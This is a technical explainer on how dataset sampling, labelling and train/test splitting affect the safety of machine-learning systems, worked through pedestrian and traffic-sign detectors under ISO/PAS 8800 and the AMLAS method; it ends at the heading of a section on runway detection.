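# How sampling, labelling and splitting a dataset affect the safety of the system trained on it

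## The three choices and how each can make a system unsafe

Supervised learning makes software from examples instead of written rules. Engineers collect examples, label each one with the answer they want, and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers. The adjusted function, called a model, then runs on inputs that nobody has labelled. Many systems that find objects in camera images, flag illness in hospital records or detect harmful text are built this way. Because the examples replace written rules, whoever assembles them makes decisions that in ordinary engineering would be written in a requirements document.

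The pedestrian detector in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the steps. It is designed for a self-driving car that has to stop at a crossing. A camera near the rear-view mirror takes 30 pictures a second, and the detector draws a box around every person it finds in them. Each example is one picture, and its label is the set of boxes a human annotator drew on it.

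Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write the training examples as n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x is the input and y its label. For a high-definition picture, x is a list of about 6.2 million numbers, one for each colour in each pixel. Paterson and colleagues assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x). Training searches for a function h that is close to f by changing the internal numbers of h to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs h(x) are from the labels y.

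A small loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones. A large model can fit coincidences in its examples, such as a shop sign that appears behind most of the pedestrians, and then fail on another street. Engineers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of the training data. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and measure the final version on the test data. A company uses the test score when it decides whether to put the detector in a car.

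### Sampling, labelling and splitting

Sampling means deciding which examples enter the dataset and in what proportions. This includes leaving some examples out, repeating others and generating artificial pictures. Labelling means attaching the answer the system should learn to each example. These answers can come from annotators, existing records, users' ratings or another model. Splitting means dividing the examples into training, validation and test data.

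People make all three choices with an operational domain in mind, the conditions in which the system has to work. For the car that Gauerhof and colleagues describe, the domain was UK roads in daylight and changing weather. A car that also drives after dark has a wider domain and needs different data, even if the software stays the same.

Each choice has a design stage and an implementation stage. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which follows the automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800, distinguishes design, which is deciding what the dataset should contain, from implementation, which is collecting, labelling, cleaning and dividing it. A design for the pedestrian detector might call for a minimum number of night pictures, a box around every person however faint, and no street that appears in both training and test data.

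Errors in design and errors in implementation need different checks. In one worked test from Abbaspour and colleagues, the design requires at least 10,000 pictures, all labelled. The delivered dataset has 11,000 pictures but only 9,500 are labelled, an implementation error that counting reveals. If the design had omitted night-time pictures, the finished dataset would match its specification exactly, and only a comparison with the operational domain would reveal the omission.

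### A worse model or an inflated test

A bad data choice can make the model worse, or it can leave the model unchanged but inflate its test result, so that a company releases a detector it would otherwise have held back. Better training data can improve the model but does not correct an inflated test result. That requires a stricter test, which does not improve the model but can stop a company from releasing a bad one.

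Sampling can make the detector unreliable and also hide the problem from its testers. If the training data has no night scenes, the detector faces a distribution shift after dusk, meaning that the data it meets in use differs from the data it was trained on, and there are no good grounds to trust its outputs there. If the test data has no night scenes either, testing won't reveal the problem. Both gaps often occur together because the same cars on the same shifts often supply both sets.

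Some missing cases could not have been collected on any shift. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations. One of them, a product owner for vehicle-fleet data, explained that the most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware. A team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10%, which on this person's figures account for 95% of the fatal accidents. Even if that one practitioner's number is wrong, crashes will still be missing from the data because they were so severe.

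Selection can also change a test score when the model has not changed. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ran the same small detector on different sets of 200 street pictures from a pool of 1,000. It detected 4.5% of the labelled pedestrians in a random set and 12.7% in a set picked for risky conditions. The risky set looks easier because the selection relied partly on the detector's own outputs, which favoured pictures in which it had found somebody. Established benchmarks have a related weakness. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), the "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, on which researchers most often compare detectors, can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car.

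Labelling errors also affect both training and testing. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in the training data, the model is trained to treat that part of the image as empty street, which pushes it towards missing similar people. If the annotator overlooks a pedestrian in the test data, the test does not count it as an error when the model misses that person. Badly drawn boxes distort test results less visibly. The car in Gauerhof and colleagues' example needs each pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres. If the annotator's box cuts off an arm or a leg, a detector can be within 50 centimetres of the box but further than that from the actual person. They therefore want boxes that contain the whole person and exceed the tightest such box by no more than 10% in any dimension.

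Checking labels with a trained model catches only some errors. One engineer whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed runs the trained model over all the data and sends back any sequence with an unusually high loss, on the theory that the label is probably wrong. This finds errors at a scale no human team could manage. But it misses errors that are consistent throughout the labels, because the model has learned them and so their loss isn't high.

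Splitting mainly affects the test, since it leaves the pictures and their labels unchanged. The danger is leakage, where the model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in use, and the results come out too good. At 30 pictures a second, neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can score well by memorising. Abbaspour and colleagues list this among the common violations of independence, which requires that test data share no source, place, object or person with the training data that would make the test easier than real use. A careless split can also make the model itself a little worse. If the validation data leak, engineers may pick the version that memorised best, and holding back rare night scenes for testing leaves fewer to train on.

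### Why average accuracy is not a safety property

Suppose the test data hold 10,000 scenes, and 50 of them show pedestrians at night. The detector misses the pedestrians in all 50 but gets the other 9,950 scenes right, so its accuracy is 99.5%. A rival detector that finds everyone at night but brakes for shadows in 100 daytime scenes scores 99.0% and looks worse. Accuracy counts every mistake equally and weights each condition by its number of test scenes, but some mistakes do more harm than others, and that harm doesn't depend on how often the condition appears in the test data.

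Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is a more useful measure. It is the share of real cases that the model detects, and on the night scenes alone it is 0 out of 50.

The same thing happens with real patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a clinical model's performance by group. For men with a high body-mass index, accuracy was 0.89 and sensitivity 0.10, with a wide margin of error, so the model missed roughly nine in ten of those who had the condition. It correctly cleared 95% of those who did not. These figures imply that only about 7% of the group had the condition, which is why accuracy was high even though the model missed most cases.

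The obvious fix is to score each condition separately, but this requires enough examples of each. In Hüger's pool of 1,000 pictures, a brightness measure tagged two as night, and the random test set of 200 contained neither. A random draw of that size misses both about 64% of the time. Even a test with 50 night scenes gives limited assurance, because a detector that misses one night pedestrian in 17 would still get through all 50 without an error about 5% of the time.

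### Representativeness, completeness and balance

A dataset is representative when its proportions match those of the operational domain. It is complete when it includes every relevant condition of that domain, however rare in use. Balance refers to the relative number of examples in each class or condition, which engineers often change on purpose for training. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson treat balance as a property of the dataset alone and completeness as a property of the dataset relative to the domain.

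Making a dataset more complete or more balanced can make it less representative. Suppose a car meets pedestrians at night in 0.5% of its driving. A representative set of 10,000 training scenes would include 50 such scenes. If a wheelchair user crosses in fog at night once in 100,000 scenes, the set most likely has no example of it, so it is incomplete. Staging or rendering a few examples makes the set more complete but less representative. Raising the night pedestrian scenes to half of the total, for balance, makes it even less representative. A model trained on that set may well detect pedestrians where there are none, and needless stops risk rear-end collisions.

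No dataset can be fully complete. For a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six features of the surroundings, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each. These make 1,728 combinations, so collecting 50 examples of each would take 86,400 pictures for this one sign.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, measured this conflict by fitting simple models to census data to predict the incomes of Californians. One training sample of 31,306 people mirrored the population by age, sex and race. Another of the same size favoured people with unusual characteristics, to cover the full range. On ordinary test data, the mirror sample gave the lower average error, 0.792 against 0.832. The coverage sample gave the smaller gap between predictions for White residents (62.2% of the data) and Native American residents (0.9%),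 0.164 against 0.240. That gap doesn't directly measure errors, but a measure that takes true incomes into account moved the same way. A different method of sampling for coverage lost much less accuracy but also closed much less of the gap. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the method, and predicting incomes is very different from dealing with pedestrians. But the reason for the trade-off applies to both, since each rare case added to a sample of fixed size replaces a common one, and common cases dominate the average.

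In safety work, covering the situations a system must handle often takes priority over matching how frequently they occur. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) gives an example specification for an emergency-braking system that requires at least 10% of the road users in the data to be wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children, proportions found on few streets. The practitioners in Gopinath and colleagues' interviews use "representative" to mean that the data covers the situations in which the system must behave safely, so a claim that a dataset is representative is ambiguous until the speaker explains what they mean.

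Using training and test data for separate purposes removes part of the conflict. Training data can be balanced, but Paterson and colleagues think test data need not be, and should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Hüger's risky set did so, and 98.5% of its pictures contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of the random set. Some of that rise follows from the definition, since only pictures in the risky groups count. Such a test is good for finding failures, but it can't be used on its own to estimate how often they will happen on the road. To estimate that, engineers can multiply the miss rate in each condition by the share of pedestrians the car will meet in that condition and add up the results, but they need to know those shares. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents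 the real distribution if nobody knows what that distribution is.

### Safety requirements and written reasons

Which compromise is acceptable depends on what the system has to do. A safety requirement is a measurable statement of what the system must do to keep risk acceptable. Gauerhof and colleagues start with a car that has to stop if someone is crossing. They estimate that at 60 kilometres an hour, the car must decide to stop by the time it is about 50 metres from the crossing if it is to stop comfortably. The detector must therefore find people on or near the crossing from that distance, and must not miss any one person in more than one frame in five. From this they derive requirements for the data, including pictures of crossings from a sufficient range of distances and a correct label on every pedestrian.

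They then compared their list with JAAD, a public dataset drawn from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. It had no British crossings, no fog and no people with disabilities, and in most pictures the pedestrians were very close to the car. They trained a detector on it and averaged its miss rate over a range of false-alarm levels. The result was 8% for unobstructed people 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, who are generally further away. Small figures are hard to detect with any data, so the dataset is probably not the only reason for the higher rate. But given the 50-metre requirement, the 47% matters much more than the overall figure of 29%.

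A safety argument, also called an assurance argument or safety case, is a structured, documented argument that the requirements are met, with evidence for each claim. Test scores supply some of the evidence. AMLAS, the assurance method of Paterson and colleagues, also asks for a written report that justifies the data requirements. A test score alone cannot justify them, because it depends on the choices behind the test data. If the same people forgot to include night-time conditions in both the training and test data, the score will not reveal the gap, but an outsider can notice it in a list of the conditions they considered.

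Choosing the target distribution is also a judgement. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, wants evidence that data are representative but sets no numerical threshold. In the paper's method, the developer records where the target distribution came from, which may be real-world data, simulation, a physical assumption or expert opinion. A close match to a badly chosen target is weak evidence that the data are representative, and a reviewer who sees only the match cannot tell whether the target was chosen well.

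A team can justify a poor dataset at length, so a written reason alone doesn't show that the dataset is good. As a modest safeguard, Hüger proposes publishing each score with a list of the risky conditions that the test data barely cover. For the 1,000 street pictures, that list includes night and glare.

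## A traffic-sign detector justified under the automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for arguing that AI in road vehicles is safe. A month later BSI, the British national standards body, published a worked example by Richard Hawkins, a safety engineer at the University of York. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a traffic-sign detector from its safety requirements through its data to its final test. The detector is an illustration rather than a fielded product, and the example covers a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. The example is valuable because Hawkins gives a reason for believing that the data meet each requirement, which other people can then check.

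### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) before a subject is settled enough for a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in the electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds. It extends two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken chip, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses signs in rain because its training data included no images of rain falls under ISO 21448.

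The specification sets no threshold that a dataset must meet. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own safety argument instead.

For datasets, Abbaspour and colleagues describe a life cycle of six phases:

- **Requirements:** engineers write down what the data must contain.
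- **Design:** they plan the cameras, roads, weather and artificial pictures that will supply it.
- **Implementation:** they collect, clean and label the pictures.
- **Verification:** they check the finished dataset against the written requirements.
- **Validation:** they check whether it suits its intended use.
- **Maintenance:** they update it when signs, roads or cameras change.

If nobody asked for night scenes, a dataset without them passes verification, and only validation can catch the omission.

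Engineers also have to analyse the requirements, the design and the implementation for gaps that could make the detector unsafe. One method they can use is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. A team takes an item, one of its parameters and a guideword such as "no", "more" or "less", and asks what would happen if the parameter deviated in that way. An example in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) combines a valve, its flow and the words "too much". For the sign detector, one row of the analysis could look like this:

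| Item and parameter | Guideword | Possible cause | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures of stop signs: number taken in heavy rain | Less | Crews postponed recording drives in bad weather | The model misses stop signs in heavy rain and the car enters a junction at speed | Require a minimum number of heavy-rain pictures and count them before training |

The same guideword leads to different causes at different phases. In the requirements phase, perhaps nobody mentioned heavy rain. In the design phase, somebody may have scheduled all the drives for July. In the implementation phase, the crews may have driven in the rain as planned, but a cleaning script may have deleted their pictures as too blurred. Each cause needs its own fix, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis at each phase.

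The quality of a HAZOP depends on the people who carry it out. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there is no systematic way to adapt the guidewords to a new subject, and the number of deviations grows rapidly if the analysts go into too much detail. Abbaspour and colleagues list three other methods that partly compensate for these weaknesses. One of them, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works back to possible causes in the data.

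ISO/PAS 8800 also requires traceability between dataset requirements and safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how requirements on the vehicle lead to requirements on the AI system, which in turn lead to requirements on the dataset. In the HAZOP row, the dataset needs a minimum number of heavy-rain pictures because the car has to see stop signs in heavy rain. If the carmaker later decides that the system will switch itself off in heavy rain, the team can use these links to find the pictures it no longer needs. If a test reveals missed signs in fog, the team can trace the problem to the data requirements it should look at again.

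The 2024 edition is still the published version, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has dropped an earlier plan for a two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements. Later parts could cover particular methods such as machine learning. According to the German standards body DIN, work began in June 2026 on two supporting reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Compliance with an ISO document is voluntary, unlike compliance with the data rules in Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act.

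### AMLAS and its four criteria for data

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how to build the safety argument, so Hawkins uses AMLAS, a method he developed with colleagues at York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a part of the safety argument, which engineers write by filling in a template with the details of their own system.

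In the data stage, engineers write requirements under four headings.

*Relevance* means that the data match the domain and the equipment. For a car, the guidance rules out aerial pictures of roads, and for a British X-ray system it rules out pictures from machines that British hospitals do not use.

*Completeness* can concern the time of day for a car, or the normal range of a blood test for a medical system.

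*Accuracy* is mostly about labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists first labelled images by majority vote and then by discussing them until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the agreed labels.

*Balance* applies to classes and also to features that vary within each class, such as a patient's sex. The guidance cites a DeepMind model that predicted kidney failure using records that were 93.6% from men. Such a dataset can have equal numbers of patients with and without kidney failure but still include few women.

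Besides justifying these requirements in writing, the engineers keep a log of how they obtained the data and a record of how they checked it against the requirements. If they reuse an existing dataset, they must explain in the log why it suits the new purpose.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists more dataset properties than the four headings in AMLAS. The nine that Abbaspour and colleagues name include completeness, accuracy and independence. Independence is not one of the AMLAS headings, although AMLAS requires it for the final test in a separate stage. A team that derives its data requirements from the four headings alone can still forget independence outside the final test, and Hawkins's example has this gap.

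AMLAS remains voluntary guidance. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page offers it for download and links to applications in satellite-based wildfire detection, emergency braking and sepsis treatment. The 2025 article by Paterson and colleagues describes it again with the same traffic-sign example. They limit AMLAS mainly to conventional models that learn from labelled data, and do not focus on large language models.

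### From missed stop signs to a number for the model

Hawkins derives the detector's requirements from the safety of the whole car. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction without slowing down, so a safety analysis has to set an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this number by the number of stop signs the car encounters over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The detector can miss a sign in one frame and still detect it in another, because the camera supplies a series of frames as the car approaches and a separate decision component combines the results. Engineers can use the frame rate, the car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road to work out how often the detector must succeed and from how far away.

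Hawkins does not show these calculations, but he gives three safety requirements that could result from them:

- **SR1:** the detector finds stop signs on the car's path, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, it reports one in less than 1% of frames. (This is Paterson and colleagues' wording; the BSI version is harder to interpret.)
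- **SR3:** it places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 is there because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. SR3 matters on motorways, where a sign may apply only to traffic on the exit.

The per-frame numbers are less strict than they look. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% allows 18 false detections a minute, so SR2 is safe only if the decision component requires several detections before it brakes. The 95% in SR1 can describe a detector that misses every sign in one frame out of 20, which is probably harmless, or one that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth. If the twentieth is a stop sign, the vehicle will run it. Gauerhof and colleagues' pedestrian requirement avoids this problem by limiting the misses for each person separately.

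Hawkins next turns the three requirements into one that engineers can measure on a model, MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. To calculate this, a tester first divides the area where the detector's box and the annotator's box overlap by the total area that the two boxes cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IOU), and a detection counts as correct if the ratio is above a chosen limit. The tester then gradually lowers the minimum confidence at which the detector reports a sign. Recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, rises, while precision, the share of its reports that are correct, usually falls. Average precision is the average of precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of this figure over classes when there are several.

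MLR2 requires the same 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

Using one number for three requirements saves work, but a detector can meet the target and still fail any of them. A detector that finds 90% of the stop-sign appearances with no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires 95%. SR3 has a similar problem. If the car judges distance from the size of the box, a box that is 5% too small in both directions makes a sign at 80 metres appear to be at about 84, an error more than three times the limit. The IOU is still 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which most tests would count as an excellent match. Hawkins says that engineers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, and he describes a check for SR3 that uses distances calculated from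 the video. The example doesn't include results from such a check, and without them the argument linking the data to road safety is weak even before it reaches the dataset.

### Five data requirements and the German pictures

The dataset contains about 52,000 pictures of signs in 43 classes, taken by cameras on German roads, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom. Hawkins derives five requirements from MLR1 and MLR2 and explains how the pictures meet each one.

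| Requirement | Why it is there | Reason for accepting the data |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance): pictures represent what the car's camera will record | A different camera or viewpoint changes how signs look | The recording camera differs from the car's but performs comparably and has the same resolution |
| DR2 (relevance): all signs are ones found on UK roads | The car will drive in the UK | Staff removed signs that do not apply there |
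| DR3 (accuracy): each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | People draw the boxes by hand, and errors grow with the size of the team | Staff received training, and reviewers checked a random sample |
| DR4 (balance): every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of pictures | The signs that matter for safety are often rare in ordinary driving | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
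| DR5 (completeness): the data include each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | The detector has to work in all of them | A count revealed too little heavy rain, so the team added artificial pictures |

The justification for DR1 covers only part of the requirement. It addresses performance and resolution but not the position of the camera on the vehicle, which Hawkins mentions in a note also matters. A camera behind the windscreen of a low car sees a sign from a different angle than one on a van. In Britain, where traffic keeps left, most signs also appear on the opposite side of the picture from those in countries that drive on the right.

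Removing German signs satisfies DR2 but doesn't add the missing British ones. This hardly matters for stop signs, because both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. The British give-way sign, however, has the words GIVE WAY on it and the German one is blank, so somebody must decide whether the German version counts. The UK regulations also define far more than 43 signs, and many of them have no pictures in the dataset, so it does not meet DR4 as written. The honest course would be to change DR4 to cover a shorter list of signs and explain why the car can do without the rest.

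Merging the wildlife signs also changes the requirement. The combined class has as many pictures as the others, but each individual sign is still rare in the dataset. This is acceptable if the car would respond to all of them in the same way, for instance by slowing down. A safety case needs that argument about the car's behaviour, but Hawkins gives only the statistical one.

Discarding speed-limit signs can undo some of the work on DR5. If 3% of those pictures show heavy rain and the team discards pictures at random, it will lose most of the rainy ones too. It would be better to discard some of the sunny pictures and keep the rainy ones. Hawkins and colleagues observed in 2021 that reading a 40 as a 70 is much worse than reading it as a 30, so the numbers on the signs need the same care.

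The team added the missing weather with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and then inspected a random sample of the results. Inspectors can judge whether the rain looks real, but it is harder for them to tell whether it affects the detector in the same way as real rain, which also wets the lens and makes the road reflect headlights. The only convincing check is to compare the detector's miss rate in artificial rain with its miss rate in any real rain the team has recorded. If the test images also use rain from the same generator, the detector may do well because it has learned to detect signs in that generator's rain, which is a form of leakage.

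None of the five requirements covers the data used to pretrain the model. To save time, the team starts with a network from a self-driving truck's vision system and trains it further. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes, which is a reasonable basis for expecting faster learning. But the truck's images, taken from a higher camera, also shaped the model, so the team should at least state in the safety argument where they came from and whether any also appear in the test data.

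### More combinations than pictures

DR5 requires pictures of each viable combination of conditions. The table behind MLR2 allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, the same number as Paterson and colleagues' list of stop-sign conditions. DR5 applies to each of the 43 classes of sign, which brings the total to 74,304. With about 52,000 pictures, the team could not cover every combination even once.

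Restricting the combinations to "viable" ones helps a little, because some conditions may never occur together, such as the thickest fog and direct glare from a low sun. But 52,000 pictures divided among 43 classes is about 1,209 per class, so the team would have to rule out 30% of the combinations just to have one picture of each that remains. One picture is too few to learn from or to measure a miss rate, and it cannot be in both the training data and the test data.

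Software testers have faced this problem for decades, and a common way out is pairwise coverage. Instead of every full combination, they require every *pair* of values to occur together somewhere. Take three conditions that are either present or absent: rain, fog and darkness. They make eight combinations, but four pictures are enough to cover all the pairs:

1. none of the three
2. rain and fog
3. rain and darkness
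4. fog and darkness

These pictures cover every combination of rain and fog (both, rain alone, fog alone and neither), and they do the same for the other two pairs of conditions.

The savings grow with the size of the table. The six conditions behind MLR2 have 183 pairs of values. Each picture has a value for all six conditions, so it covers 15 pairs. About 20 well-chosen combinations cover all 183 pairs, and at least 16 are needed because rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 pairs. With 50 pictures of each combination, 43 classes would need about 43,000 pictures, which is fewer than the team has.

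A team cannot schedule fog or glare, so real drives will not produce those 20 combinations. The team can instead use the 183 pairs as a checklist, count how often each occurs in the collected data, and stage or generate pictures only for pairs that are missing or too rare. DR5 could then state a requirement that a program can check: "For each class of sign, every possible pair of conditions occurs in at least 50 pictures."

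Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three conditions. The four pictures in the small example, for instance, never show rain, fog and darkness together. Testers of ordinary software accept this gap because most known faults need only one or two conditions to appear. There is less reason to expect that of a detector, because each disturbance removes some visible detail and a sign may become unrecognisable only when three occur together. Hawkins names fog, obscuration and low light as particularly difficult in combination. The team could cover all triples, which would take at least 64 combinations per class, still far fewer than 1,728. Alternatively, it could cover all pairs and add the few triples that experts fear most.

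### What balancing does to the detector's confidence

Balanced training data help a model learn rare signs, but they also change what its scores mean. Suppose engineers train a simple model to decide whether a region of a picture shows a stop sign. Half of the training examples show one, but only 1% of the regions the model processes on the road do. If the model is well calibrated on its training data, 90% of the training examples with a score of 0.9 show stop signs. On the road, only about 8% of the regions with that score do.

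Bayes' rule explains the difference. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after seeing the picture = odds before seeing it × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often such a picture occurs among stop signs than among other things. Balancing changes the odds before seeing the picture but leaves the strength of the evidence alone, provided that the stop signs in the training data look like those on the road and the same is true of everything else. The correction therefore removes the old starting odds and puts in the new ones:

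odds in use = odds from the model × (odds of the class in use ÷ odds of the class in training)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The odds of the class were 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 in training and are 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0101, in use. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 0.0101 = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.091 ÷ 1.091, or about 0.083.

A balanced set of 43 classes is less extreme than a balanced set of two, since each class makes up 2.3% of the signs instead of half. Engineers apply the same correction by multiplying each class's score by the class's share in use, dividing by its share in training, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives equal scores to a stop sign and another sign that is ten times as common on the road, the corrected probabilities are about 9% and 91%.

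If there is an 8% chance that a sign is a stop sign, braking is right when missing a real stop sign is more than about 11 times as bad as stopping for nothing. That is plausible at a junction but doubtful on a motorway. Balancing the dataset raises the model's scores for rare signs. This may be the cautious choice, but the size of the increase depends on how many examples of each sign the dataset contains, not on the harm each error would cause. It is safer to correct the scores first and then set the braking threshold explicitly.

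The correction matters in Hawkins's design because the decision component combines the detector's output with other information. He mentions a system that uses GPS to estimate how likely a stop sign is at the car's location. If a map gives a 50% chance of a stop sign at the next junction, a score of 0.9 from the balanced model needs no correction. On an open road, the same score is much too high. Three consecutive frames scoring 0.9 would raise the 1% starting chance to 88% if they were independent evidence. They are not, because an advertising board that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

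The same distortion can affect test results. A detector exactly at the limits of SR1 and SR2 finds 95% of stop signs and raises false alarms in 1% of the other frames. On 10,000 test frames, half of them with a stop sign, it makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, so its precision is 99%. On 10,000 road frames, of which 100 have a stop sign, the same detector makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, so its precision is 49%. Because MLR1 is based on precision, the 0.90 it requires means little without a stated mix of frames to measure it on. SR1 and SR2 do not depend on the mix, because each sets a rate within one kind of frame.

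### A separate test, with more fog than the road

Hawkins divides the pictures into development data, internal test data and verification data. These correspond to training, validation and test data. The internal test data counts as validation data because the team uses it to choose between many candidate models. He wants people who had no part in the development to assemble the verification data. Someone who has spent months on a detector knows what it is good at, and may unintentionally choose test pictures that suit it.

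The testers aim to find failures, so they do not balance the test data. They add images taken at the extremes of each condition, and images of combinations of conditions that human drivers or earlier automated systems found difficult. Where they have no real images, they alter existing ones.

Fog receives the most attention because the car's sensors work poorly in it. The detector should be at least as good as a competent human driver at finding stop signs in fog. The team uses DeepCert, a tool that combines tests with mathematical proof, to increase an artificial haze until the model fails. The chosen model keeps its average precision at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues call their version of the graph of precision against haze illustrative. Before the result can support the comparison with human drivers, somebody has to translate a haze level of 0.5 into metres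 of visibility and measure how well people find stop signs at that visibility. If the detector then falls short, Hawkins allows for renegotiating the requirement, for example by restricting the car to thinner fog.

Using separate teams for training and testing is a safeguard only if the teams also use separate pictures. Hawkins does not say where the test team's pictures come from, or whose "existing" pictures that team alters. If both teams use pictures from the same German drives, the final test may include signs that also appeared in the training data.

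### Thirty pictures of one sign

The split between training and validation data raises the same concern. The team sets aside 20% of the pictures in each class for validation, but Hawkins does not say whether all the pictures of one physical sign go into the same set. None of DR1 to DR5 requires this, because they follow the four headings of AMLAS, which do not include independence.

How much this matters depends on how many pictures each sign has. Hawkins does not name his dataset, but judging by the totals, it may come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public dataset with just under 52,000 pictures in 43 classes and about 30 frames of each physical sign, taken as a car drove towards it. This is only a reasonable guess, because two details fit badly. GTSRB has a single class for wild animals, so there would be nothing to merge, and its pictures are close crops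 of individual signs, whereas a detector has to learn to find signs in a whole street scene. Still, any dataset cut from video will have many frames per sign, so GTSRB's figure of about 30 is reasonable to use in the calculation.

With 30 frames per sign and a random 20% of frames set aside for validation, an average sign has 24 frames in training and six in validation. The chance that a validation frame has none of the other 29 frames of its sign in the training data is 0.2^29, which is effectively zero. A model that memorised the training signs would then score well in validation, and the team uses that score to choose among its candidate models.

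Putting all frames of a sign in either the training set or the test set removes this leak, and splitting by whole streets is stricter still. But 30 frames of one sign contain much less information than frames of 30 different signs. If a branch hides half the sign, the detector may miss it in most of the frames, and those misses are evidence about only one difficult sign.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. Let each frame be a hit or a miss with variance v, and let any two frames of the same sign have correlation r. The sum over m frames of one sign then has variance

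m·v + m(m − 1)·r·v = m·v × [1 + (m − 1)·r]

If the frames were independent, the variance would be m·v, so the term in brackets is the factor by which correlation increases the variance. Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. Suppose a test has 3,000 frames of stop signs, 30 for each of 100 signs, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same sign. The factor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the test is as informative as one with about 3,000 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 194 independent frames.

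The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a team should estimate the real value from its own results. The effective number would be about 770 at a correlation of 0.1 and about 110 at 0.9, both far below 3,000.

The difference affects whether a test can support SR1. To be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 95%, a team with 3,000 independent frames needs a measured rate of about 95.7%. A team with the equivalent of 194 independent frames needs about 97.6%. A detector that scores 96.5% would pass the first calculation, which is the one people make when they simply count frames, but fail the second.

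Hawkins's validation data would be weaker than this. If the 52,000 pictures were spread evenly over 43 classes, a 20% validation split would contain about 242 pictures of stop signs. These would show roughly eight physical signs if the team kept all pictures of each sign in the same split. At the same correlation, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent frames, which is too few to reliably distinguish a detector that finds 95% of stop signs from one that finds 85%.

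Recording more frames of the same signs would hardly help. Recording 60 frames of each of the 100 signs instead of 30 would double the total to 6,000 but raise the effective number only from 194 to 197. Adding another 100 signs with 30 frames each would give the same total and raise the effective number to 387.

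## Runway detection for aircraft and the aviation rules on data

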